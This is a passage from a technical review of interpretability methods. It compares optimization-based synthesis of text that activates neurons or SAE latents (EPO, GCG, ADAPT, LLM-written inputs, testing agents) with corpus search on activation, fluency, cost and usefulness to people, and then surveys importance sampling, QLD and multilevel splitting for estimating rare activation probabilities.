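| EPO, Thompson and colleagues | 12 | 300 | 8 |
| EPO, Shabalin and colleagues | 20 | 750 | 8 |
| EPO, Graham and colleagues | 36 | 150 | 8 |

EPO ran for a sixth of the rounds that its developers used, and it was optimizing partly for fluency while the comparison counted only activation. The result shows that ADAPT is good at finding strong activations quickly, but not how EPO would have done with more time.

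ADAPT can also look for text that activates two latents together. For one latent that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet". The search worked for pairs in which one latent responds to a specific token and the other to a broad context. If two latents require different tokens at the same position, it may be impossible to activate both at once.

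### Rewriting several tokens at once

Graham and colleagues developed two versions of EPO for cases where no single swap helps but a coordinated change would.

In the EPO-Assist version, the algorithm pauses every 50 rounds and shows GPT-4o its current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o looks for what the best ones have in common and writes new candidates, including grammatical paraphrases of the leading prompts. The algorithm adds these to the population and resumes its swaps. GPT-4o is given no description of the latent, so it can draw inferences only from prompts the optimizer has already found.

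EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text by using the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the algorithm keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation, keeps each of the others with 25% probability, and has LLaDA rewrite the rest. This restores some grammar around the tokens that activate the unit. The method requires an objective that assigns a value to each token, which an SAE latent provides but many behaviours do not.

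The gains over ordinary EPO were modest. Among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than EPO for 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 51 to 70%). EPO-Assist did so for 57%, but its interval of 47 to 66% includes 50%.

The same restriction on fluency reversed the ranking of EPO and GCG. Cardoso and colleagues counted any prompt and had GCG optimize six prompts in parallel, and they found that GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents. Graham and colleagues had GCG optimize one prompt and counted only prompts in the permitted fluency range. They found that EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents. GCG produced no prompt in that range for about a fifth of the latents.

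### How much the results vary

EPO's results vary between runs despite its restarts. In the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, each run's final maximum activation fell between 2.4 and 10.2. Each run's best activation among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats varied even more, from 0 to 8.6.

A researcher can compensate by repeating the optimization. If each independent run has probability $q$ of finding the pattern, the chance that all $R$ runs miss it is $(1-q)^R$. With $q=0.3$, three runs all miss it 34% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 3% of the time. If no starting point leads the algorithm to the pattern, more runs won't find it.

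Cardoso and colleagues traced this variation in GCG partly to the quality of the gradient estimates. They returned to the prompts from earlier runs on 50 latents and tested new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this ranking were hardly more likely to raise the activation than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

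These 1,024 tokens make up only 0.4% of the vocabulary. When the researchers drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked parts contained more improvements. The gradient therefore helps to narrow the choice to a shortlist, but it is a poor guide to the order within it, where improvements were spread evenly. The gradient also ranked some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, near the bottom. A gradient shortlist would exclude these tokens, but replacements that the model predicts can include them.

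The result also depends on which random swaps GCG tries during a run. The researchers ran GCG on 50 latents, mostly hard ones, three times from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the latent's highest activation in the corpus.

A starting prompt generated by the language model led to a higher activation than one made of random tokens in 62% of cases. That probably overstates the benefit of natural starting text, because the experiment used only one prompt of each kind, and the researchers had chosen the two that performed best and worst of six in the main benchmark.

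### Whether a fluency penalty helps

Cardoso and colleagues tested two ways a fluency penalty might help. It might steer the optimizer away from dead ends full of gibberish, or it might produce prompts that people find easier to interpret.

To test the first, they added penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to GCG on the set of mostly hard latents. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty hindered the optimization. However, they applied it from the first round, so the experiment doesn't test ADAPT's schedule, which increases the penalty gradually and leaves the early search almost unrestricted.

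For the second, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). GCG scored about the same with a penalty of 1 as with no penalty, and ADAPT scored significantly higher than both. Ratings for plain GCG rose with activation (correlation 0.65), even though its prompts were not fluent. The raters could see an explanation of each latent and its top examples, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known pattern. Working out an unknown pattern from a garbled prompt is harder, and fluency could matter more for that task.

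Fluency also matters for judging whether real users might activate a unit. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in deployment and harder to detect. To check cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, they asked five people to rate 80 sentences, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cross-entropy. Very low cross-entropy is a less reliable sign of fluency, since repeating one word can also produce it.

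### Inputs written by language models

A language model can also write candidate inputs from a description of the unit, with no optimization. *SAEExplainer* instructs the language model to write natural, grammatical sentences of 15 to 30 words that vary in subject and phrasing and clearly match the description. The researcher runs the sentences through the model under study and keeps those that activate the unit most.

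Sentences that a language model writes from a unit's description are easy to read, but they depend on that description. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the descriptions and top examples from Neuronpedia and asked for sentences that would strongly activate each latent. One latent responded mostly to the number "1", but its description was misleading, and GPT-4o's sentences barely activated it. The versions of EPO, which did not use the description, found inputs that activated it strongly.

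EPO beat GPT-4o for 97% of latents in that comparison, although the fluency range of 3 to 9 nats excluded more than half of GPT-4o's sentences. With all sentences included, GPT-4o's average activation rose from 0.45 to 0.68 times the corpus maximum, still far below EPO's 3.3.

A rarely active unit may have no description, because descriptions usually come from corpus examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to write text starting from the unit's direction.

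### Agents that test their guesses

In recent systems, a language model can revise a unit's description based on how the unit responds. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations from a latent's ten top-activating examples and writes a text to test each one. After measuring the activation, the system accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and writes a different test to investigate why the expected activation did not appear.

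Neuronpedia's explanation for one latent in Qwen3-4B was negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Top examples alone can't rule out such near misses, because they contain only text that activates the latent.

Han and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how reliably new text written from an explanation activates the latent it describes. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the agent's explanations scored 0.67 and Neuronpedia's scored 0.12. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the agent's scored only 0.23 and Neuronpedia's 0.12. These scores are rough because each covers only ten latents, but they suggest that text written from even a tested explanation can often fail to activate the latent.

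These agents all base their first guesses on corpus examples. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, DAFI, that can start without them by scanning the vocabulary. It places each of Gemma 2's 255,994 ordinary tokens in a short template, such as the start marker followed by the token, and records which ones activate the latent. The scan uses no gradients, can't get stuck in a local optimum, and tests rare tokens the same way as common ones. In one test, it found that "endforeach", a programming keyword, strongly activated a latent whose stored Neuronpedia examples did not include it.

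A scan of single tokens misses latents that need context to activate. No single token activated one latent in layer 18. The agent then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 of the tokens activated the latent, with "soundness" and "flawless" among the strongest. The choice of "Despite" mattered because testing every pair of tokens would take about 65 billion inputs.

Scanning was nearly as good a starting point as corpus examples. Liu and colleagues scored explanations by combining how often texts that fit the explanation activated the latent with how often closely related texts that didn't fit left the latent inactive. Across 100 latents, the score was 88.5% when the agent started from a scan and 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. Before the agent refined its explanations, the scores were further apart, at 72.7% and 82.1%.

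Tan, He and colleagues (2026) examined how well agents interpret their own experiments in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They reversed the task by giving ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking them to find the matching latent among 131,072. The agents wrote texts that contained the concept and similar texts that did not, then compared activations. The best agent's choices averaged 93 and the experts' choices 99, on a scale where 100 means a latent perfectly separates the concept from the alternatives.

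The agents did worse at finding latents that were among the most active on the concept, where the best agent scored 75 and the experts scored 100. Tan and colleagues report that agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements. A researcher who uses such an agent should therefore keep the texts and activations it collected and check its conclusion against them.

### Starting from corpus examples

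Optimization can also start from text that a corpus search found. If the algorithm keeps the best prompt it has tried, including the first, the result will activate the unit at least as strongly as the corpus example. Gumbel-softmax doesn't guarantee this, which is how Bäuerle and Wexler could start from a top-activating sentence and end with lower activation.

For a rare unit, even a weak example can help, because the optimizer can start from text that already activates the unit. But swaps from one example tend to produce variations on it, so if the corpus contains only one of the patterns that activate the unit, every run may return to that pattern. Nguyen and colleagues used clustered photographs. The equivalent for text would be to group the top examples by theme, start one run from each group, and start several more from random or model-generated text.

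There is little evidence for choosing between these starting points. Graham and colleagues began from random passages of web text, which are natural but have no connection to the unit in particular. None of these studies ran the same optimizer on the same units from both top examples and random text, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A mixture of starts is safer, since it takes no more compute than the same number of runs from a single kind of text.

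## Comparing what search and synthesis find, and what they cost

Synthesis usually produces a higher activation than any passage a corpus search returns, sometimes several times higher. But the largest gaps come from studies that searched very little text, left out the rarest units and gave synthesis far more computing time. When the search covered 100 million tokens and the synthesized text had to be fairly fluent, search did slightly better.

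### Which reaches the higher activation

| Study | Units | Text searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poerner and colleagues | 160 randomly chosen neurons in the projection layer | 566,435 image captions | Synthesis higher on average |
| Thompson and colleagues | One neuron | 500 million tokens | Synthesis higher by 1 to 1.5 at equal fluency |
| Thompson and colleagues | 350 random directions | 100 million tokens | Synthesis higher with no fluency limit, search slightly higher with one |
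| Graham and colleagues | 102 latents | About 4.7 million tokens | Synthesis higher for 95 to 97% |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 512 latents | 10 million tokens | Synthesis higher for 31% |

In the oldest of these comparisons, from 2018, Poerner and colleagues compared one optimized five-word sequence with the highest-activating five-word sequence in the captions. For the "race" neuron, the caption sequence, "finish line at a horse", had an activation of 9.45, and the optimized one, which also mentioned motorcycles, reached 13.32. They concluded that corpus search had revealed only part of what the neuron responds to. That may be true, but the second or tenth best caption sequence might also have mentioned motorcycles. The optimized sequence also strung related words together without grammar, which captions rarely do, and this probably accounts for some of the extra activation.

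The comparison is fairer when it accounts for fluency. Thompson and colleagues plotted the prompts from their 60 runs on the "example" neuron alongside the 64 most activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4 nats, close to the Pile's average, the synthesized prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the passages did. One of these prompts, ending in "so for example", reached 7.34. Synthesis therefore found stronger activations even among fairly natural prompts, though the margin was modest and the comparison covered only one neuron.

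The same researchers also chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for text whose residual stream vector pointed as far as possible along each one. Synthesis did best when all prompts were allowed. When they excluded synthesized prompts with a cross-entropy of 6 or more, passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better, though the results were broadly similar. They did not apply this limit to the Pile passages, which they considered natural by definition. If cross-entropy is roughly normally distributed, about 2% of Pile passages of that length would have been excluded, and the passages that point furthest along a random direction may well include some of them. The comparison therefore slightly favours search.

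ContextBench, which contains 205 latents, shows the widest margins over corpus search, though its published win rates appear to cover only the 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B. Graham and colleagues counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats and compared each method with the top examples stored by Neuronpedia. EPO and its two variants reached a higher activation than those examples for 95 to 97% of the latents, and GCG did so for 69%. GPT-4o, which was given each latent's description and top examples, did so for 17%. On average, EPO-Inpainting reached 3.8 times the highest activation in the corpus, and ordinary EPO reached 3.1 times.

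Two details make these multiples less impressive. One corpus passage has a listed activation 35 times its latent's corpus maximum, which should be impossible if both were measured the same way, so some of the stored maxima may be unreliable. The advantage also shrank when the researchers optimized and scored the average activation over the whole text instead of the highest at any token. EPO then beat the top corpus examples for 67% of latents, EPO-Assist for 58% and EPO-Inpainting for 50%. Much of the gain evidently comes from high activations on a few tokens.

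Cardoso and colleagues used two measures on their 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers. The *activation ratio* is the synthesized prompt's activation divided by the highest activation in the corpus. The *activation rank* is the prompt's place among the latent's top 15 distinct corpus examples, from 1 (higher activation than all of them) to 16 (lower than all of them). ADAPT had or matched the highest average ratio in every layer, and its results varied less across layers than GCG's. The researchers counted a rank in the top five as a success, a cut-off they call arbitrary, so a prompt can succeed even if four corpus passages activate the latent more.

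### What the synthesized inputs added

Finding an input that activates a unit more strongly is useful mainly if it changes the explanation of the unit. In ContextBench, the top examples of one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities. Synthesized prompts that named famous people from the past activated it more strongly, so an explanation based on the top examples alone would have been too narrow. Synthesis also showed that the description of the latent for the number "1" was misleading.

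Neither discovery required unusual text. Any large corpus contains many mentions of dead celebrities and many 1s, so a longer search might have led to the same corrections. A longer search might also have found the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues argue that this would take a large dataset, but they looked only at the top 64 passages. Correctly spelled phrases could have filled all 64 even if the typo appeared many times. Their combinations of "example" and "i.e." are better evidence for synthesis, since people seldom write them. However, a synthesized input may activate a unit by a different route through the model than natural text does.

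Liu and colleagues scanned the vocabulary for tokens that activate a latent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia had 45 stored examples for this latent, mostly of the English word "the". The scan found 22 single tokens that activated it, none of which appeared in those examples. They included "InThe", the Italian "Nella", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. An explanation based on Italian words for "in the" then predicted correctly for every test text. The researchers chose this case as an illustration and acknowledge that the tokens may occur elsewhere in the corpus.

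Over all 100 latents in that study, corpus examples were the better starting point. Texts that fit the final explanations activated the latent 91.6% of the time when the agent had started from corpus examples, and 84.8% when it had started from a scan. The two kinds of explanation excluded near misses about equally well, at 91.2% and 92.6% respectively. Scans of isolated tokens can find things that a short list of passages misses, but they evidently miss more than the list does.

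### Whether a larger corpus would close the gap

ContextBench and ADAPT both relied on Neuronpedia's stored examples. For the SAEs in question, Liu and colleagues report that Neuronpedia searched 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. That is less than a hundredth of the text that Thompson and colleagues searched for the "example" neuron. Some of the advantage of synthesis must come from the small size of Neuronpedia's corpus.

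An estimate of how much depends on the tail of the latent's activations. Take a latent that is active on one token in 100,000, the lowest density ContextBench allowed. It would have about 47 active tokens in 4.7 million. If its activations have an exponential tail with scale $\beta$, the highest of them would typically be about

$$\beta\ln 47\approx 3.9\beta.$$

In 500 million tokens, the latent would be active on about 5,000 tokens, with a typical maximum of $\beta\ln 5{,}000\approx 8.5\beta$, or 2.2 times that in 4.7 million tokens. Matching EPO-Inpainting's average of 3.8 times would take more than 200 billion tokens. For a latent 100 times as dense, the same increase from 4.7 million to 500 million tokens would raise the maximum by only about 55%.

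On these assumptions, a larger corpus would considerably narrow the gap for the rarer latents but not close it. The gap would close sooner if the tail followed a power law, and might never close if the tail were bounded. The average ratio of 3.8 is also hard to match because a few latents with ratios above 20 raise it.

Studies of how the top examples change with corpus size are hard to find. The nearest is *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which counted how often pairs of latents in adjacent layers were active together. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of the latent pairs were active together no more than ten times in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the figure fell to 86%. The researchers also tried 100 million tokens but settled on 10 million because they judged the improvement to be small. That was reasonable for measuring how similar latents are,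 but 10 million tokens may not be enough to find a latent's strongest activation, which depends on the rarest text.

The switch from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile showed that the kind of text may matter as much as the amount. Paulo and colleagues also found that, on RedPajama-v2, the share of latents with fewer than 200 activations was much smaller in an SAE with 16,000 latents than in the one with 131,000. They suggested that the larger SAE had learned more latents specific to its training data. For those latents, changing the corpus could help more than searching ten times as much text from the same one.

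### What the comparisons show about rare units

ContextBench measures how far synthesis can raise the activation of latents that search has already found, not whether synthesis can recover rare units. Graham and colleagues excluded latents active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because results for latents that never activate would be hard to interpret. Even the rarest latents that remained should have had dozens of active tokens in Neuronpedia's corpus. The "low density" group is not very rare either, since for Gemma it includes any remaining latent active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, or one in 1,000.

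ADAPT has no stated minimum density, so its latents could be rarer than ContextBench allowed. According to the paper's appendix, Cardoso and colleagues took the first 1,000 latents of each layer and sorted them by density, by how concentrated their activation is within a passage, and by how many different tokens activate them. They then sampled evenly from the low, middle and high ranges. But they calculated concentration and token variety from top examples, and the activation ratio is divided by a corpus maximum, so a latent that never activated in the corpus could not have been included.

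De Schamphelaere and colleagues' results are more relevant because they separate latents by rarity. Their text-writing model activated fewer of the rarest quarter of latents than corpus text did, and usually far less strongly. The model doesn't optimize what it writes, so EPO or ADAPT might do better, though an advantage on common latents may not extend to rare ones.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They sampled 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that nothing in its corpus had activated them. With no examples to work from, they described each latent from its effect on the model's output. They calculated which tokens the latent's direction makes more or less likely, and artificially raised its activation to see which predictions changed most.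 They then tested 1,600 candidate inputs per latent: 150 sentences that Google's Gemini wrote from the resulting descriptions, and 1,450 short sequences assembled from the affected tokens.

Some 62% of the latents from the residual stream became active on at least one input, compared with only 9.1% of those from SAEs trained on the model's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. Of the 576 latents that became active, 423 responded to a simple input, a start marker followed by one token, while only 70 responded to a sentence from Gemini. Scanning the whole vocabulary would find all the single-token cases without having to guess inputs from the output.

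These results show that many supposedly dead latents can activate, but searching a larger corpus might also have found those activations. If a latent never activates in 4.7 million tokens, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about $6\times10^{-7}$ on its density. A latent at that bound would activate about 300 times in 500 million tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also counted even weak activations as successes, and a token immediately after a start marker is an unusual context for a latent. Random tokens in the same position would be a useful control. If they activated the latents just as often, the guesses from the output would have contributed little.

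### Which kind of example helps people more

Most evidence on which examples people find more useful comes from older work on image networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people natural or synthesized images that activated a unit in the network Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural images, 82% after seeing synthesized ones, and close to 50% when they saw no examples.

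Ten people took part in that experiment, and a second one with 23 people had similar results. Participants who saw natural images were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. With only one example, accuracy was 73% for a natural image and 65% for a synthesized one. Experience with such networks made no significant difference. Natural images remained better even for units that earlier researchers had picked because their synthesized images were easy to interpret.

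The later experiment with covered patches, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found no such gap between synthesized images and dataset samples. Natural examples may therefore be particularly good for predicting responses to other natural examples. Borowski and colleagues took both the natural examples and the test photographs from the same dataset. That design suits someone who wants to know how a network handles ordinary photographs, but it can't measure whether a synthesized image reveals something the dataset lacks.

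The human ratings of ADAPT's prompts have a related limitation. Cardoso and colleagues had raters give a 4 instead of a 5 to prompts with a clear pattern that differed from the corpus examples, such as the same concept in another language. The scale therefore slightly penalizes prompts that add to what search found. The ratings also don't show whether people learn more from synthesized text or from real passages. That comparison would need a test like the one with photographs, including some passages unlike anything in the searched corpus.

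### What each procedure costs

Because one scan serves every unit but synthesis needs a separate run for each, synthesis is cheaper for a few units and search for many. If a scan covers $N$ tokens with a model of $P$ parameters on a chip that performs $R$ operations per second, and synthesis takes $t$ seconds per unit, the costs are equal at

$$U=\frac{2PN}{Rt}$$

units. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per latent for Gemma 2 2B on one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. A scan of 1 billion tokens takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, at $10^{14}$ operations per second, so the break-even point is $40{,}000/80=500$ latents.

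This comparison mixes a measured time with a calculated one, and $10^{14}$ operations per second is optimistic for an A40. At half that speed, the scan would take 22 hours and the break-even point would be 1,000 latents. The formula also omits the small amount of computation the SAE needs and the time to load the text. The number of synthesis runs per unit matters more than either, as the table shows. The table assumes $10^{14}$ operations per second for every scan, while the EPO times come from an RTX A6000, a workstation chip.

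| Synthesis | Model | Time per unit | Scan of 1 billion tokens | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, one run | Gemma 2 2B | 80 seconds | 11 hours | 500 units |
| EPO, three runs, as in ContextBench | Gemma 2 2B | 8 minutes | 11 hours | 85 units |
| EPO, one run | Pythia-12B | 200 seconds | 67 hours | 1,200 units |
| EPO, 60 runs, as for the "example" neuron | Pythia-12B | 3.3 hours | 67 hours | 20 units |

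The number of latents at which synthesis becomes slower than search grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. With ADAPT's timing, synthesis for one latent takes as long as searching 2 million tokens. Scanning Neuronpedia's 4.7 million tokens would take about three minutes, so synthesis becomes slower at the third latent.

ContextBench therefore compared methods that used very different amounts of compute. Three EPO runs for each of 102 latents take about 13 hours at the time per step that Graham and colleagues measured. In that time, a corpus scan at the assumed speed could cover 1.2 billion tokens, about 250 times as much text as the stored examples came from. A fairer test would give both methods the same computing time, but published comparisons of that kind are hard to find. For the "example" neuron, by contrast, the estimated 33-hour search of the Pile is about ten times as long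 as the 60 EPO runs.

Scanning the vocabulary takes much less compute than optimization. Liu and colleagues ran one scan of 512,000 tokens for all their latents, then follow-up scans that averaged 83,000 tokens per latent. For a single latent, the total was 87% less than the 4.7 million tokens in Neuronpedia's corpus. For 100 latents, it was 86% more. The two methods use equal numbers of tokens at about 51 latents, or at about 6,000 if the corpus has 500 million tokens. Only five latents needed follow-up scans, so the number of tokens per latent varied widely. These counts exclude the agent's own work. Its complete analysis of a latent, including the latent's effect on the output, used about 760,000 tokens of a much larger language model, which probably took more compute than either kind of scan.

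Whether search or synthesis is faster for a single rare unit depends on how rare the unit is. In the 80 seconds that one ADAPT run takes, a search can cover 2 million tokens. By the rule of three, that search has at least a 95% chance of finding an activation if the unit is active on at least 1.5 tokens per million and its activations are independent. If each active document contains 20 activations, the density must be 20 times higher for the same chance. For rarer units, one synthesis run is faster than an adequate search, provided the run succeeds. A unit with a density of $10^{-10}$ would probably not activate during the entire 11-hour scan, while ten failed ADAPT runs would take only 13 minutes.

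## Estimating how often a rare activation occurs in real use

Synthesizing an input that activates a unit doesn't show how often the unit activates when people use the model. The unit may activate on a huge number of ordinary sentences, or only on that input. Researchers have developed ways to estimate the probability of very rare events, mostly events in a model's output.

### Why one prompt's fluency is not enough

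It is tempting to assume that a fluent prompt is a likely one. But any particular passage is extremely unlikely, however natural it is. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile average 3.7 nats per token, as Thompson and colleagues measured. A passage with exactly that average has a total of $12\times3.7=44.4$ nats, so its probability is

$$e^{-44.4}\approx5\times10^{-20}.$$

Someone who read a trillion random passages would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding this passage. A passage one standard deviation less fluent is another 500,000 times less likely, and the Pile also contains many such passages.

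What matters is the total probability of all the inputs that activate the unit:

$$P=\sum_{x:\,a(x)>\tau}p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use. If a trillion different passages activate a unit and each has a probability of $5\times10^{-20}$, the total is $5\times10^{-8}$, and the unit will activate regularly in a busy service. If only one of them does, the unit will probably never activate.

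An unnatural prompt can instead make an activation seem rarer than it is. The prompt ending in "example f.ie." averages 8.02 nats per token, which gives the whole prompt a probability of about $2\times10^{-42}$. But if the last few tokens are enough to activate the neuron, almost anything can come before them, so the relevant probability is that of the ending alone, which is far higher.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2\times10^{56}$ passages of 12 tokens. Researchers estimate the sum from samples instead.

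### Importance sampling

If a researcher draws inputs from $p$ itself, a rare activation will almost never appear. *Importance sampling* draws them from another distribution, $q$, that makes the activation more common, and then corrects for the change:

$$P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{a(x)>\tau\}\right].$$

The last factor is 1 if the input activates the unit and 0 if it doesn't. An input that is 1,000 times as common under $q$ as in real use gets a weight of 1/1,000.

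Suppose inputs consist of two independent tokens, each of which is "i.e." with probability 0.001, and a unit activates only when both are. The true probability is one in a million. The researcher draws from a $q$ that gives "i.e." a probability of 0.5 in each position, so about 25 of 100 samples activate the unit. Each of these has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2=4\times10^{-6}$, and the estimate is

$$\frac{25\times4\times10^{-6}}{100}=10^{-6}.$$

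Its standard error is about 17%. Direct sampling would need 33 million inputs to be as precise.

The method can fail when $q$ rarely produces some of the inputs that activate the unit. Suppose the unit also activates whenever the first token is "ejemplo", which has a natural probability of one in 100,000. The true total is now $1.1\times10^{-5}$, but $q$ produces "ejemplo" in only one sample in 200,000. Nearly every run of 100 samples will miss it and return an estimate that is 11 times too low. The method is still correct on average, but only because about one run in 2,000 returns an estimate of about 2%. A researcher who sees only one run, or even ten, has no sign that the estimate is missing anything.

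Wu and Hilton developed two versions that use gradients to choose $q$. They were estimating how often random inputs make a particular target token the model's top prediction, so their gradients show how each input token affects the target token's score.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position separately. It starts with the natural probabilities, draws a batch of inputs, and computes the average gradient for every possible token at every position. Tokens that appear to raise the target's score become more probable:

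$$q_i(w)\propto p_i(w)\,e^{s_i(w)/T},$$

where $s_i(w)$ is the average gradient for token $w$ at position $i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how far $q$ departs from $p$. The next batch comes from the adjusted distribution, and the process repeats. Because ITGIS scores each token separately, it can't represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must be the same".

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it scores the whole input:

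$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T},$$

where $M(x)$ is the target's score on input $x$. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the swap by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$. It discards the early part of the walk and weights the rest.

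MHIS adapts its proposals from GCG, so it is close to synthesis, but it can calculate the weight of each input it visits. An ordinary EPO run can't provide an estimate because nobody knows how likely it was to produce each of its prompts.

### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an activating input, which would happen with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. *Activation extrapolation* doesn't need an activating input, because it fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare activation.

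Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the vector from which the model computes its output scores. They collect this vector for $n$ random inputs and rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. They then find the shortest rescaled vector that would produce the target token, and split each sampled vector into a part $v_i$ along that direction and a remainder $w_i$. If the two parts are independent, any $v_i$ could have occurred with any $w_j$. QLD therefore tries all the combinations and reports the share that would produce the target:

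$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\bigl|\{(i,j): v_i+w_j \text{ produces the target}\}\bigr|.$$

With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting the $v_i$ makes it possible to count the successful ones without testing each pair.

Recombining the two parts helps more when they contribute more evenly to the event, and it doesn't help if $v_i$ alone determines the outcome. In an idealized Gaussian case with an even split, QLD needs about $P^{-1/2}$ samples, or 10,000 for a probability of $10^{-8}$, while direct sampling needs 100 million.

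Independence is also a strong assumption, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was the limiting factor, because more samples should have removed the other errors.

### The first comparison

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small language models with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial input distributions that draw each token independently. One produces hexadecimal strings, another produces English words in random order, and a third fills in a template of the form "A for … R for … C for …". For each model and distribution, they ran $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities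 between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

Each method had a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once. The score depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
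|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to score differences | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to more complex interactions between tokens in larger models. These results are averages, and performance varied a lot by type of input. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on the template inputs, where ITGIS hardly improved on a constant guess, but ITGIS was better on random Spanish words.

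These scores make methods that often return zero look better than they are. An estimate of zero gives an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A researcher studying a real unit can't make this adjustment because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment and added a method based on *multilevel splitting*, which writes one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If 40% of inputs pass a first threshold, 40% of those pass a higher one, and so on, the share that passes 20 thresholds is $0.4^{20}\approx10^{-8}$. Each 40% step can be estimated separately, so there is no need to wait for such a rare event to occur by chance.

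Parulekar and Liu apply this to the model's internal vectors instead of its text:

1. Take 2,000 vectors from ordinary inputs and measure how close each one is to producing the target token.
2. Set a threshold that the best 40% pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 vectors again.
4. Move each copy in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.

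The last three steps repeat until the threshold reaches the point where the model predicts the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed in each round. During the random steps, a distribution fitted to ordinary vectors determines which moves are plausible.

They scored the methods with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. One setting of the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, while another penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. The table gives the average loss for the one-, two- and four-layer models, and lower is better.

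| Method | Roughly equal penalties | Heavier penalty for underestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 860 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

The ranking of the two older approaches reversed. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them, and without the fitted curve those zeros hurt its results badly. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD that had worsened its results.

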